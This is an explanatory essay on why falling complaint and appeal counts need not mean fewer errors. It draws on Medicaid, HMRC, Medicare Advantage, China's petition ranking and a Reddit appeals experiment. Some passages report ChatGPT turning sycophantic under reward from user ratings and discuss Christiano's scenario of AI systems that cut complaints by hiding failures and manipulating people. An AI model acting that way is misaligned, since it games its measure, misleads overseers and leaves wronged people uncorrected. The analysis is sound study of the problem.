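# AI systems that reduce complaints instead of errors

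## How complaints and appeals are used to correct automated decisions

Governments and companies use automated systems to decide who gets a benefit or a loan, which posts stay on a social media platform, and how a chatbot answers a question. The people affected are often the first to notice when these systems make mistakes, so most organisations offer some way to object, such as an appeal form, a complaints line or a thumbs-down button. They use the objections to correct individual decisions, and also count them to judge, or even train, the system that made the decisions. However, a system can draw fewer objections without making fewer mistakes.

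Marie Noon's case shows how errors are usually corrected. Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, has a rare inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid, public health insurance for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. KFF Health News reported in *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* that she qualified through a scheme for disabled adults who work. Medicaid is supposed to count only half of some disabled applicants' earnings. But Michigan's eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte operates, did not register Noon's disability and applied the wrong income formula. The state refused her application in September.

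Noon phoned the state, but the staff knew nothing about the scheme she had applied to. She paid hundreds of dollars for her prescriptions, cut back on doctor's visits and kept appealing with help from Anastassia Kolosova, a disability rights lawyer. The state approved her in January 2026. Deloitte says it found no anomalies causing routine refusals of disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no systemic problem.

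### The right to contest a decision

Contestation is any challenge to a decision by a person it affects: a complaint, an appeal, a request for review or a negative rating. Contestability is the ability to make such a challenge. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue that it requires an explanation of the decision, a way for people to object, and a process for the organisation to review the decision when they do.

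Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as broader than recourse, a term some computer scientists use for a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. Recourse assumes that the decision was correct. If Michigan had offered Noon recourse, it might have advised her to earn less, but she needed a way to say that the state had used the wrong formula.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. When the exception is consent or a contract, Article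 22(3) requires the organisation to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and "contest the decision" (official wording, reproduced in ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*).

Article 22(3) has a narrow scope. Many decisions about public benefits would rest on a statute, which must then supply the safeguards. Decisions in which an official takes a real part fall outside Article 22. Article 22(3) also does not specify what a review should look like. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but leaves open how to carry it out.

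Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises a European Commission proposal that would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on their position on simplifying data protection rules.

### Reopening a case and counting complaints

Noon's appeals got her insurance, but it is much less clear whether they changed anything for the next disabled worker who applies. Kolosova has been unable to get a meeting with Michigan officials to find out what went wrong, and her organisation hears from perhaps two or three people a month about refusals under the same scheme. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Designing for Contestation* that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a fault built into an algorithm, and suggest that a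 third-party audit may be better suited to finding one.

Objections do sometimes reach the system itself. In September 2024 a lobbyist for Michigan's mental health providers wrote to a state official that people with disabilities were landing automatically in Plan First, a limited programme covering family planning and sexual health. In January 2025, KFF Health News reports, the state changed the software so that it evaluates every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. (The state says it did this to address advocates' concerns and "not to correct system errors".)

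An organisation can also count complaints and use the total as a measure of performance. Totals are easy to collect and report, but they can be badly misleading, as a recent British case shows.

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, used airline travel data to look for people who had moved abroad and were still claiming child benefit. It suspended payments to 23,794 claimants while it asked them for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that 38% were ineligible. HMRC confirmed another 59% (more than 14,000 claimants) as eligible or cleared them because employment records showed them working in the UK. It had relaxed its evidence rules by then, so the 59% may include some people who were not entitled.

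HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from people affected by this. Yet as evidence of claimants' experience, it gave the auditors the low level of complaints and the small sum it had paid in compensation, £3,200 shared among 51 people. The complaint figure covered all of HMRC's compliance work on child benefit, so a rise in one part of that work could easily go unnoticed in the total. Compensation depends largely on somebody having complained, so the small sum adds little independent evidence. The rising number of phone calls alerted HMRC in mid-October, around the time that journalists and members of parliament took up the matter.

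HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff made each decision to suspend, so this was data matching with human sign-off. That hardly changes the problem with relying on complaint counts. HMRC took the low number of complaints as reassurance, and the number was a bad guide even though HMRC was not trying to reduce it.

### Training on reward and user ratings

A developer can also use people's objections to train the system. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the clearest example. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Later training adjusts the model to increase a numerical score called a reward.

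In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same question and human raters choose the one they prefer. People could never score every answer, so developers usually train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the reward. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the first model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and repeats this many thousands of times. The reward measures what raters liked, or would probably have liked, and nothing in the process directly checks whether an answer is true. The method works in large part because raters tend to dislike answers they can see are false.

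Ratings from ordinary users can enter training in the same way, with a thumbs-down lowering the reward. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this went wrong in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. OpenAI reported in 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy. The company said one cause was a reward based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

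Products with generative AI features now commonly ask users to rate their output. Frik and colleagues, who worked with eBay, inspected 40 such products and found that 32 asked for feedback, including six of eBay's own. Thumbs up and down were the most common format, often with a list of preset reasons or a box for comments. The products almost always asked for negative feedback and much less often for positive. Some hid the buttons until the user hovered over the answer or, on a phone, pressed and held it. The preset reasons always covered the quality of the output, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

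The researchers also tested a prototype on 13 eBay users. Some of those who had to report a serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, at first ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds more widely, counting thumbs ratings will tend to miss the failures that matter most.

User feedback is still useful because it contains information that models fail to find by themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert an error into each of 2,000 answers, for instance by swapping a name or reversing a condition. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated user's remark about the error. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86% of the errors without the remark and 96% with it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B,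 fixed 43% without it and 78% with it.

A repeat of the test used 1,000 examples from real conversations. The larger model went from 70% to 89% and the smaller from 26% to 53%. These figures deserve less weight because an answer counted as "fixed" here if it did what the user's remark called for, and users can be wrong. The automatic grader also agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors.

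Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a reason to doubt that developers could skip the users and have another AI model grade the answers. They took real conversations in which only the revision made with the user's remark had fixed the problem, and showed both revisions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could also declare a tie. It preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. So the judge often failed to pick out the improvement that came from the user's remark, even when shown the corrected answer.

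The researchers used a model to filter the users' remarks, and it classed only 48% as pointing to something that would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal preference. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and mention afterwards that it should be vegan.

### From injury to claim

In 1980 the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described the stages that lead to a complaint as "naming, blaming, claiming". Naming is noticing that one has suffered a harm, blaming is attributing it to a person or institution, and claiming is demanding redress from whoever seems responsible. People drop out at each stage, so everything an organisation learns from complaints comes from those who are left.

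The letter made clear that Noon had no coverage, but to see that the refusal was wrong she had to know about an earnings rule that Michigan's own phone staff could not explain. She needed a lawyer to trace the refusal to her disability, which the system had not registered, and the state still does not accept that the system has a general fault. The claim took about four months, and Noon says she wanted to give up more times than she can count. If she had, the state's records would show a refusal and no successful appeal. In a complaint count, a wrong decision that nobody challenges looks the same as a correct one.

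Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content moderation gives some evidence of how many people do not appeal. According to a summary by Lyons and colleagues, 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who did not appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. The survey does not show how many of the 245 had a good case, but its results make the absence of an appeal weak evidence that a decision was right.

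### Goodhart's law

Organisations usually count complaints to learn about errors, so the count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

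Regressional Goodhart can happen without anyone behaving badly. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, picking the option with the highest score partly selects for lucky noise, so that option will on average do worse on the goal than its score suggests. An agency that tries ten systems and keeps the one with the fewest complaints will tend to keep one whose applicants happened to complain less than usual.

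In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a fall from 500 complaints a month to 400 may well reflect better decisions, but a month with no complaints probably means the complaints phone line isn't working.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the organisation's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If a manager tells staff to log complaints as "enquiries", the complaint count will fall without any change in the decisions.

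Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. For example, a contractor whose bonus depends on a low complaint count may approve everyone who seems likely to object and refuse anyone else it wants to.

Training an AI system to lower the complaint count most closely resembles the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in particular a version that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator rewards an agent for changing a measure, and the agent changes it through another cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant.

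Complaints have several such causes, and the stages of naming, blaming and claiming are a fair list of them. A system can come to exploit these causes without intending to, if training covers enough variations and reinforces whatever lowers the number of complaints. How far this goes depends on what the system controls. A model that only outputs yes or no can change little besides who gets refused, but one that also writes the refusal letter and answers the phone can affect whether people notice an error, whom they blame and whether they bother to claim.

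The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a general argument of this kind about AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). He contrasted goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, with the harder ones that people care about, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well on reported crime, since a police force can try many strategies and see which ones lower the figure. But the figure falls both when there is less crime and when victims stop reporting it.

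Christiano expected the goals of reducing complaints and reducing errors to diverge as optimisation grew stronger. *What failure looks like* describes law enforcement that reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. People correct the measures as they notice problems, until the system becomes too complex for them to keep up.

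Christiano offered no data for this forecast. A reply on the same forum, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, questioned whether this part of the scenario was likely enough to worry about, though it called none of its three objections decisive. The reply does identify the most important premise, that machine learning favours easily measured goals far more strongly than human institutions do. Police forces could discourage complaints long before neural networks existed, but Christiano expected worse from machine learning because it can try far more strategies than any police chief could.

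## Why fewer complaints need not mean fewer errors

The number of complaints depends on both how many decisions are wrong and how people respond to them. A short formula separates these two factors. With fairly ordinary numbers in the formula, discouraging complaints reduces the count more than fixing half of the errors does.

### The complaint formula

Suppose a system makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A wronged person has to notice the error (probability n), think it worth contesting (b) and actually file a complaint (f). These steps roughly match naming, blaming and claiming. Some people also complain about correct decisions, at a rate u. The expected number of complaints is:

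N[e·n·b·f + (1 − e)·u]

The part with e·n·b·f gives the justified complaints, those about wrong decisions, and the part with u gives the unjustified ones.

Here b is the probability among people who have noticed the error, and f is the probability among those who also think it worth contesting. Multiplying n, b and f is therefore valid even if they are related (people who spot an error quickly may also be keener to contest it). The formula leaves out how serious an error is, so a wrongly refused cancer scan counts the same as a wrongly refused walking frame.

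The number of justified complaints is the product of e, n, b and f, so halving any one of these factors halves the number. Nobody can tell from the number which factor changed.

### A worked example

An agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong, so it wrongs 5,000 people. Half of them notice (n = 0.5), which leaves 2,500. Of those, 40% think the error is worth contesting (b = 0.4), which leaves 1,000, and half of those file (f = 0.5). The agency receives these 500 justified complaints and another 190 unjustified ones, because 0.2% of the 95,000 people with correct decisions also complain (u = 0.002). The total is 690 complaints. The remaining 4,500 of the 5,000 errors go uncontested.

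The table compares three ways to reduce the total. The overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse. We assume for now that reviewers are always right.

| | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | Total | Overturn rate | Uncontested errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 190 | 690 | 72% | 4,500 |
| Errors halved | 250 | 195 | 445 | 56% | 2,250 |
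| Everyone's willingness to file halved | 250 | 95 | 345 | 72% | 4,750 |
| Noticing halved | 250 | 190 | 440 | 57% | 4,750 |

To halve its errors, the agency has to get 2,500 more decisions right. Total complaints then fall to 445. Unjustified complaints rise slightly, because people have more correct decisions to complain about.

Halving everyone's willingness to file lowers the total to 345 complaints. That is 100 fewer than if the agency had halved its errors, even though it has fixed nothing and 250 more errors go uncontested. Halving how often people notice errors lowers the total to 440, which is also slightly fewer than if the agency had halved its errors.

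In the example, a 1% cut in n, b or f removes 5 complaints. A 1% cut in the error rate removes 4.9, because a few of the people who now get correct decisions will still complain. Because the gains are so close, rewarding a manager or an AI system for a low complaint total will usually favour cutting whatever is cheapest to cut. Leaving a sentence out of a refusal letter costs nothing, while fixing errors tends to be expensive because it takes better data, more staff time or a better model.

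Small cuts also compound. If n, b and f each fall by 10%, justified complaints fall by 27%, from 500 to about 365. Each change might look too small to question.

Reducing n, b or f is what Manheim and Garrabrant call an intermediary intervention, because each is a link between the error and the complaint. Under the formula, if nobody notices errors (n = 0), every remaining complaint is unjustified, and fixing errors would slightly raise the total number of complaints.

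### Why the overturn rate does not settle the matter

An obvious remedy is to check how many complaints are right. A low overturn rate sounds reassuring because it means most people who objected had no case.

If the agency halves its errors, an official would see 445 complaints and an overturn rate of 56%, down from 72%. If half as many people notice the errors instead, the official would see 440 complaints and a rate of 57%. Complaint totals of this size typically vary by about 21 through chance alone, so the official couldn't use a gap of five to tell the two cases apart. The gap would disappear if the rate of unjustified complaints also rose from 0.2% to 0.205% in the second case.

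Reviewing complaints splits the total into only two numbers, but the formula has five unknowns. The number of justified complaints gives the product e·n·b·f but not the individual factors. The number of unjustified complaints depends on (1 − e)·u, and a change in e barely affects that product when errors are rare. Someone would have to check a random sample of the decisions themselves to tell the two cases apart.

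Halving everyone's willingness to file does look different, because the overturn rate stays at 72%. A careful official might find it suspicious that this rate held steady while complaints halved. But an honest agency could produce almost the same figures. If it halved its errors and also halved u by explaining its correct decisions better, it would receive about 348 complaints and overturn 72% of them.

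Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected a fifth of justified complaints and got everything else right, the overturn rate at the starting point would be 58% instead of 72%. That is close to the rate if the agency had halved its errors, even though its decisions would be no better.

### Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is a real case with unusually detailed figures. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the cover. Many expensive services are covered only if the insurer approves them in advance, which is called prior authorisation. Insurers increasingly use software, including AI, to handle requests for approval.

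In 2024, the latest year with figures for both appeals and their results, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

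Insurers overturned about 80% of the refusals that were appealed, but that was only about 9% of all refusals. They upheld another 2% or so on appeal, and nobody appealed against the remaining 88.5%, around 3.6 million refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeal figures alone are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, to 98%, if none were.

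KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a newer overturn rate, 67% for 2025, but it is less useful. It covers only non-urgent requests to six of the largest insurers, so the drop from 80.7% may not mean that anything changed. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% might have rejected every appeal or received none.

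A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, shows how applying an overturn rate to all refusals can mislead. The suit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth knows the model has a 90% error rate. Their main support for the figure is their claim, made "upon information and belief", that over 90% of the refusals patients challenge are reversed.

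The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, successful appeals would show errors in about 0.18% of refusals and leave the rest unknown. (The 0.2% is itself shaky, because it comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act.)

A 90% overturn rate cannot show that the AI model in the UnitedHealth lawsuit is wrong nine times out of ten, though the model may well be bad. The lawsuit continues, and posts about an AI with a 90% error rate were still spreading in September 2026, as Wendell Potter noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

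### Who appeals

People don't appeal refusals at random, so the overturn rate among appeals may not apply to all refusals. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a similar problem in law in 1984, when they argued that disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews how the idea has developed since.

In Priest and Klein's model, each side estimates the strength of the case with some error, and the two sides settle unless they disagree enough about the plaintiff's chances. In a close case, a modest difference in how they read the facts can lead one side to put those chances at 50% and the other at 16%. In a hopeless case, the same difference might give 2.2% and 0.1%, too small a disagreement to justify the cost of a trial. So close cases tend to go to court and clear ones to settle.

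Appeals against an insurer's refusal usually involve no negotiation. The patient or doctor decides alone whether to appeal, weighing the chance of winning against the effort. A patient whose doctor calls the refusal absurd is more likely to appeal than one whose doctor half expected it. If that is typical, errors will be more common among appealed refusals than among the rest.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts read the files of medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. A study of thirteenth-century private prosecutions found the reverse. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases the parties fought out, and 37% in cases they had tried to settle. Research on New York lawsuits found little or no selection. Guessing how appealed cases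 differ from the rest is therefore risky without checking some of the rest.

*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined a random sample of refusals by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed 247 case files, and doctors joined them where the answer depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13.3% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

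According to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed refusals in the same year. Applying that rate to all refusals would have overestimated the number of errors about sixfold.

In the sample, insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful refusals within three months, mostly because a patient or doctor had appealed. Every appeal against a wrongful refusal succeeded. So n·b·f was probably about 0.2, twice the value in the worked example, though this estimate is based on few cases.

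Two of the cases show the difference an appeal makes. An insurer refused a CT scan for an 81-year-old with cancer of the lining of the womb, and the doctor got it approved five weeks later by appealing and sending more information. Another insurer refused a chest CT scan for a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath, because it wanted an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for CT scans doesn't require one, and the inspectors' doctors thought the scan was necessary to rule out an aneurysm. That refusal still stood three months later. Both refusals count as errors in the sample, but only the first would count in the overturn rate.

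The 13.3% figure is open to some dispute. Medicare officials told the inspectors that insurers may add their own clinical criteria as long as these do not contradict Medicare's. The official guidance was too vague for the inspectors to say whether Medicare would consider all of these refusals improper.

An overturned refusal is not always an error either. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. This could help explain a mismatch in the 2019 figures. KFF's numbers imply that insurers overturned at least 6% of all refusals, while the inspectors estimated that only 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months. The comparison is rough because the two sources cover different insurers and periods.

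### Overturn rates for different kinds of care

More recent figures show that comparing overturn rates can be misleading. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the inspectors' findings on three kinds of care that patients may need after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | All refusals overturned |
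|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Insurers overturned a fairly similar share of all their refusals for nursing facilities (17%) and long-term hospitals (13%), although the overturn rates among appeals make their decisions about nursing facilities seem far worse. One possible explanation is that the strongest cases are the most likely to be appealed. Only 18% of nursing facility refusals led to an appeal, so nearly all of those appeals may have been good ones. For long-term hospitals, 36% of refusals did, and those appeals may have included more doubtful cases.

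This pattern does not hold everywhere. Among the big insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the smallest share of refusals appealed (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%). The kinds of care in the table also differ in many other ways, perhaps including how often insurers wrongly refuse them.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that the 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities shows some patients did not at first get care they needed. It says the rate also "raises concerns" about refusals nobody appealed, but does not estimate how many of those were wrong. The report also found that insurers overturned 97% of appealed nursing facility refusals by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict. So the lawsuit's figure of over 90% is believable as an overturn rate, at least for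 this kind of care.

Insurers may also reverse a refusal for reasons that have little to do with who was right. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, its public quality score. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer reversing the refusal to letting the case go further. The inspectors have suggested, more charitably, that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal.

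Either explanation would fit the figures for 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, but KFF found rates of 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in Affordable Care Act plans, neither of which has automatic outside review. These programmes serve different people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the review rules. But it is a good reason not to treat the outcome of an appeal as proof that the refusal was right or wrong.

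### When complaint counts do track errors

Complaint counts are a good guide to errors when n, b, f and u stay fixed. In the worked example, each percentage point on the error rate then adds 98 complaints to a base of 200, so a fall from 690 complaints to 592 would mean that the error rate had dropped from 5% to 4%. The agency could tell that its decisions had improved without knowing the four values, as long as none of them had changed. It would still have to allow for chance, which typically shifts a total of 690 by about 26, so it could easily miss an improvement of a quarter of a percentage point.

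The assumption that complaints track errors is most plausible over short periods, when similar people get the same letters and use the same complaint form. If complaints triple the day after a software update, the update has probably introduced errors, since people's ability to notice errors rarely changes that much overnight. The comparison is much weaker if the update also changed the letters.

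The assumption that people appeal a constant share of refusals is hard to defend over several years. In Medicare Advantage, that share rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, which would increase the number of appeals by about half even if insurers refused the same number of requests. The rise could mean that more refusals were wrong, or that patients and doctors had become more willing to challenge them.

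Scholars disagree about whether changes in success rates can help here. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) argues that selection is only partial, so the share of trials that plaintiffs win can still support valid conclusions. Gelbach (2016) calls the use of such data to measure changes in legal rules "unduly optimistic".

The Medicare Advantage figures give some support to both views. The overturn rate stayed above 80% every year while appeals became more common. If people had already been appealing against all the worst refusals in 2019, the extra appeals should have succeeded less often. They apparently did not, which suggests that many refusals insurers would reverse still go unappealed. But insurers that give way to avoid outside review could produce the same pattern.

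A change that helps people can also increase complaints. Suppose the agency in the worked example starts sending clearer letters. People with correct decisions understand them better, so unjustified complaints fall from 190 to 95. But the share of wronged people who notice the error rises from 50% to 70%, so justified complaints rise from 500 to 700. The total goes up from 690 to 795, although the agency makes no more errors and can now correct 200 more of them. Managers who judge the agency by the total will be tempted to bring back the old letters.

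## Making complaints harder to file

An organisation can also reduce complaints by making them harder to file, without changing its letters. Discouragement means lowering the chance that a person who believes a decision wronged them files a complaint. In the complaint formula, it reduces f, the chance that someone who thinks an error is worth contesting files a complaint. It often reduces b as well, because people who expect a struggle may decide that contesting the error isn't worth it. As the worked example showed, discouragement can lower the number of complaints more than halving the errors would.

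The mildest way to discourage complaints is to add friction, which is the time, effort, cost or delay involved in complaining. Long forms and fees are examples. Delay can do the most damage because a successful complaint may come too late to help, as when a patient who needs a scan this month wins an appeal next spring.

Some people give up because they cannot reach a human. This matters most when the designers of a menu or form did not foresee the person's problem, since the person may then have no way to describe it. But reaching someone does not guarantee help, as Noon found when she phoned the state.

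Retaliation means punishing people for complaining, or threatening to. Filling out a form takes most people a few minutes, and someone with a serious grievance may gladly do it. But fear of punishment can silence people no matter how good their case is, and punishing one person can deter many others who hear about it.

### The Chinese petition ranking

From 2005 to 2013, China graded its regions partly on how few complaints their residents took to higher authorities. Residents made these complaints, called petitions, through *xinfang* ("letters and visits"), a system that dates from the 1950s and runs separately from the courts. According to the human rights organisation Dui Hua, many petitions concern disputes with local officials, for example over seized land or demolished homes. Petitioners often expect no help from those officials, so they travel to the provincial capital or to Beijing.

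National regulations made officials answerable for neglecting petitions from May 2005. According to Shine's *Make your plea*, the State Bureau for Letters and Calls had planned only to criticise officials openly for mishandling complaints. This soon became a public ranking in which regions with more petitions received worse grades in their annual assessment. Dui Hua reports that even one petitioner registering a complaint in Beijing could seriously harm a local official's career.

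A petitioner counted against the region whether or not the complaint was justified. An official could therefore improve the figures by settling a land dispute, or by stopping the landowner on the way to Beijing. Many officials chose to stop petitioners. Local government agents intercepted them and held them in shabby hostels that became known as "black jails". Officials also sent petitioners to labour camps, psychiatric hospitals and so-called study classes.

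Shine describes a group of 11 petitioners who travelled to Beijing from Henan province in April 2012. Their captors confined six of them and forced four to go home. Ten people later went to prison for the illegal detentions.

In August of that year, the authorities in Yongzhou, a city in Hunan province, sentenced Tang Hui to 18 months in a labour camp. She had been petitioning for justice for her daughter, who was raped and forced into prostitution at age 11, and had accused the local police of falsifying evidence. After heavy media coverage, the authorities revoked the sentence within eight days. Villages and counties around Yongzhou had been warned that they would lose points if local complaints reached the city's departments or Beijing.

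The local government reportedly spent millions of yuan fighting Tang, so suppressing a complaint could be expensive. But the officials were spending public money, and their own careers were at risk.

In a 2013 article that Dui Hua translated, the newspaper columnist Yao Wenhui wrote that the regulations were supposed to make officials resolve problems locally, but that superiors had come to judge officials by how many petitioners they "resolved".

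The government dropped the ranking in stages. South China Morning Post's *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted* reported that the State Bureau had received orders to stop compiling its monthly table after new national leaders took office in March 2013. In November, the *Beijing News* reported that China planned to scrap the ranking system, according to Caixin's *Papering over the Cracks* (2013).

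Duan Feng, deputy director of a petitioning office in a western province, welcomed the news. He said the office would no longer have to worry about the "petitioning figures" and could concentrate on handling complaints rather than stemming them, which implies that it had been stemming them before. But he was reacting to an announcement, so his comment is weak evidence that anything changed afterwards.

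The practice also seemed likely to continue. In May 2013, after the national table had stopped, the Communist Party secretary of the city of Hefei called for monthly rankings of its counties and districts. Officials in the two worst places would be "invited to tea", a euphemism for a disciplinary meeting. They could lose their posts if their area was at the top of the list three months in a row.

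Yao thought local officials would try to block petitioners even without a ranking, because a petition to Beijing exposes what those officials have done. That seems right, and it makes the ranking's effect hard to measure. The press reports give examples rather than counts, so they cannot show how much detentions rose when the ranking began or fell when it ended. They do show that officials used their power over complainants, and that the assessment gave them a strong reason to do so.

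Chinese judges worked under similar pressure. The legal scholar Carl Minzner has described court rules that penalised judges when a higher court reversed their rulings, and pressure on courts to keep unhappy litigants from petitioning. A judge could reduce the risk of reversal by asking the higher court how to decide a case before ruling. The losing side could still appeal, but the appeal would go to the court that had already advised the judge.

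### The case for some friction

There is a serious defence of obstacles milder than black jails. Complaints are often easy to send but slow to review, and reviewers have limited time. If complaining takes a little effort, people with a good case should still find it worthwhile, while people who are only venting or trying their luck should drop out. In the formula, friction would then reduce u, the rate of complaints about correct decisions, much more than it reduces f for people wronged by a decision.

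This screening defence assumes that complainants have a fair idea of how strong their case is, and that those with strong cases can bear the burden of complaining. Neither assumption is safe in general. Noon had a very good case and still often wanted to give up.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested the screening defence in an experiment on the discussion site Reddit. Volunteers moderate each Reddit community and can ban users who break its rules. A banned user can appeal by replying to the ban message with a single sentence, but a careful moderator may then read through the user's history and ask several follow-up questions. Reddit communities banned over 4.9 million users in 2021, so if even 5% of them appealed, moderators would have had about 250,000 appeals to read.

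The researchers worked with the moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members. They built a bot that answers each appeal with a link to a form and hides the appeal from moderators until the user completes the form. The form asks users to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain their behaviour and say how they might act differently in future. Users also have to pick which of five comments the community should allow. Those who finished the form took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds.

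From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 users who appealed permanent bans either to this process or to the ordinary one. They did not tell the users about the experiment.

| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11% | 10% |
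| Granted, as a share of appeals moderators could see | 11% | 32% |

About 70% of the users who received the form never completed it. Moderators reviewed only 30% of the appeals in that group, yet they granted nearly as many as in the other group (42 versus 48). The difference could easily be due to chance.

### What AppealMod can say about screening

The experiment supports the screening defence. If the form had put everyone off equally, and moderators had judged the remaining appeals as usual, they would have granted about 14 appeals in the AppealMod group instead of 42.

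Atreja and colleagues also tested directly whether users with stronger appeals were more likely to complete the form. They trained a simple statistical model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the words of the first message, which users write before they see the form. A user whose predicted chance of success was 10 percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of completing the form. By their fitted equation, about 26% of users with almost no predicted chance of success would complete it, compared with 66% of those with a 50% chance. The form therefore favoured stronger appeals, but about a third of users with a 50% chance would still have dropped out.

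The similar number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the form did no harm. With groups of this size, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of about 5.5 percentage points to a gain of about 2.5. Only 11% of appeals succeeded under the ordinary process, so the results are compatible with the form having prevented half of the reinstatements that would otherwise have happened, or none of them.

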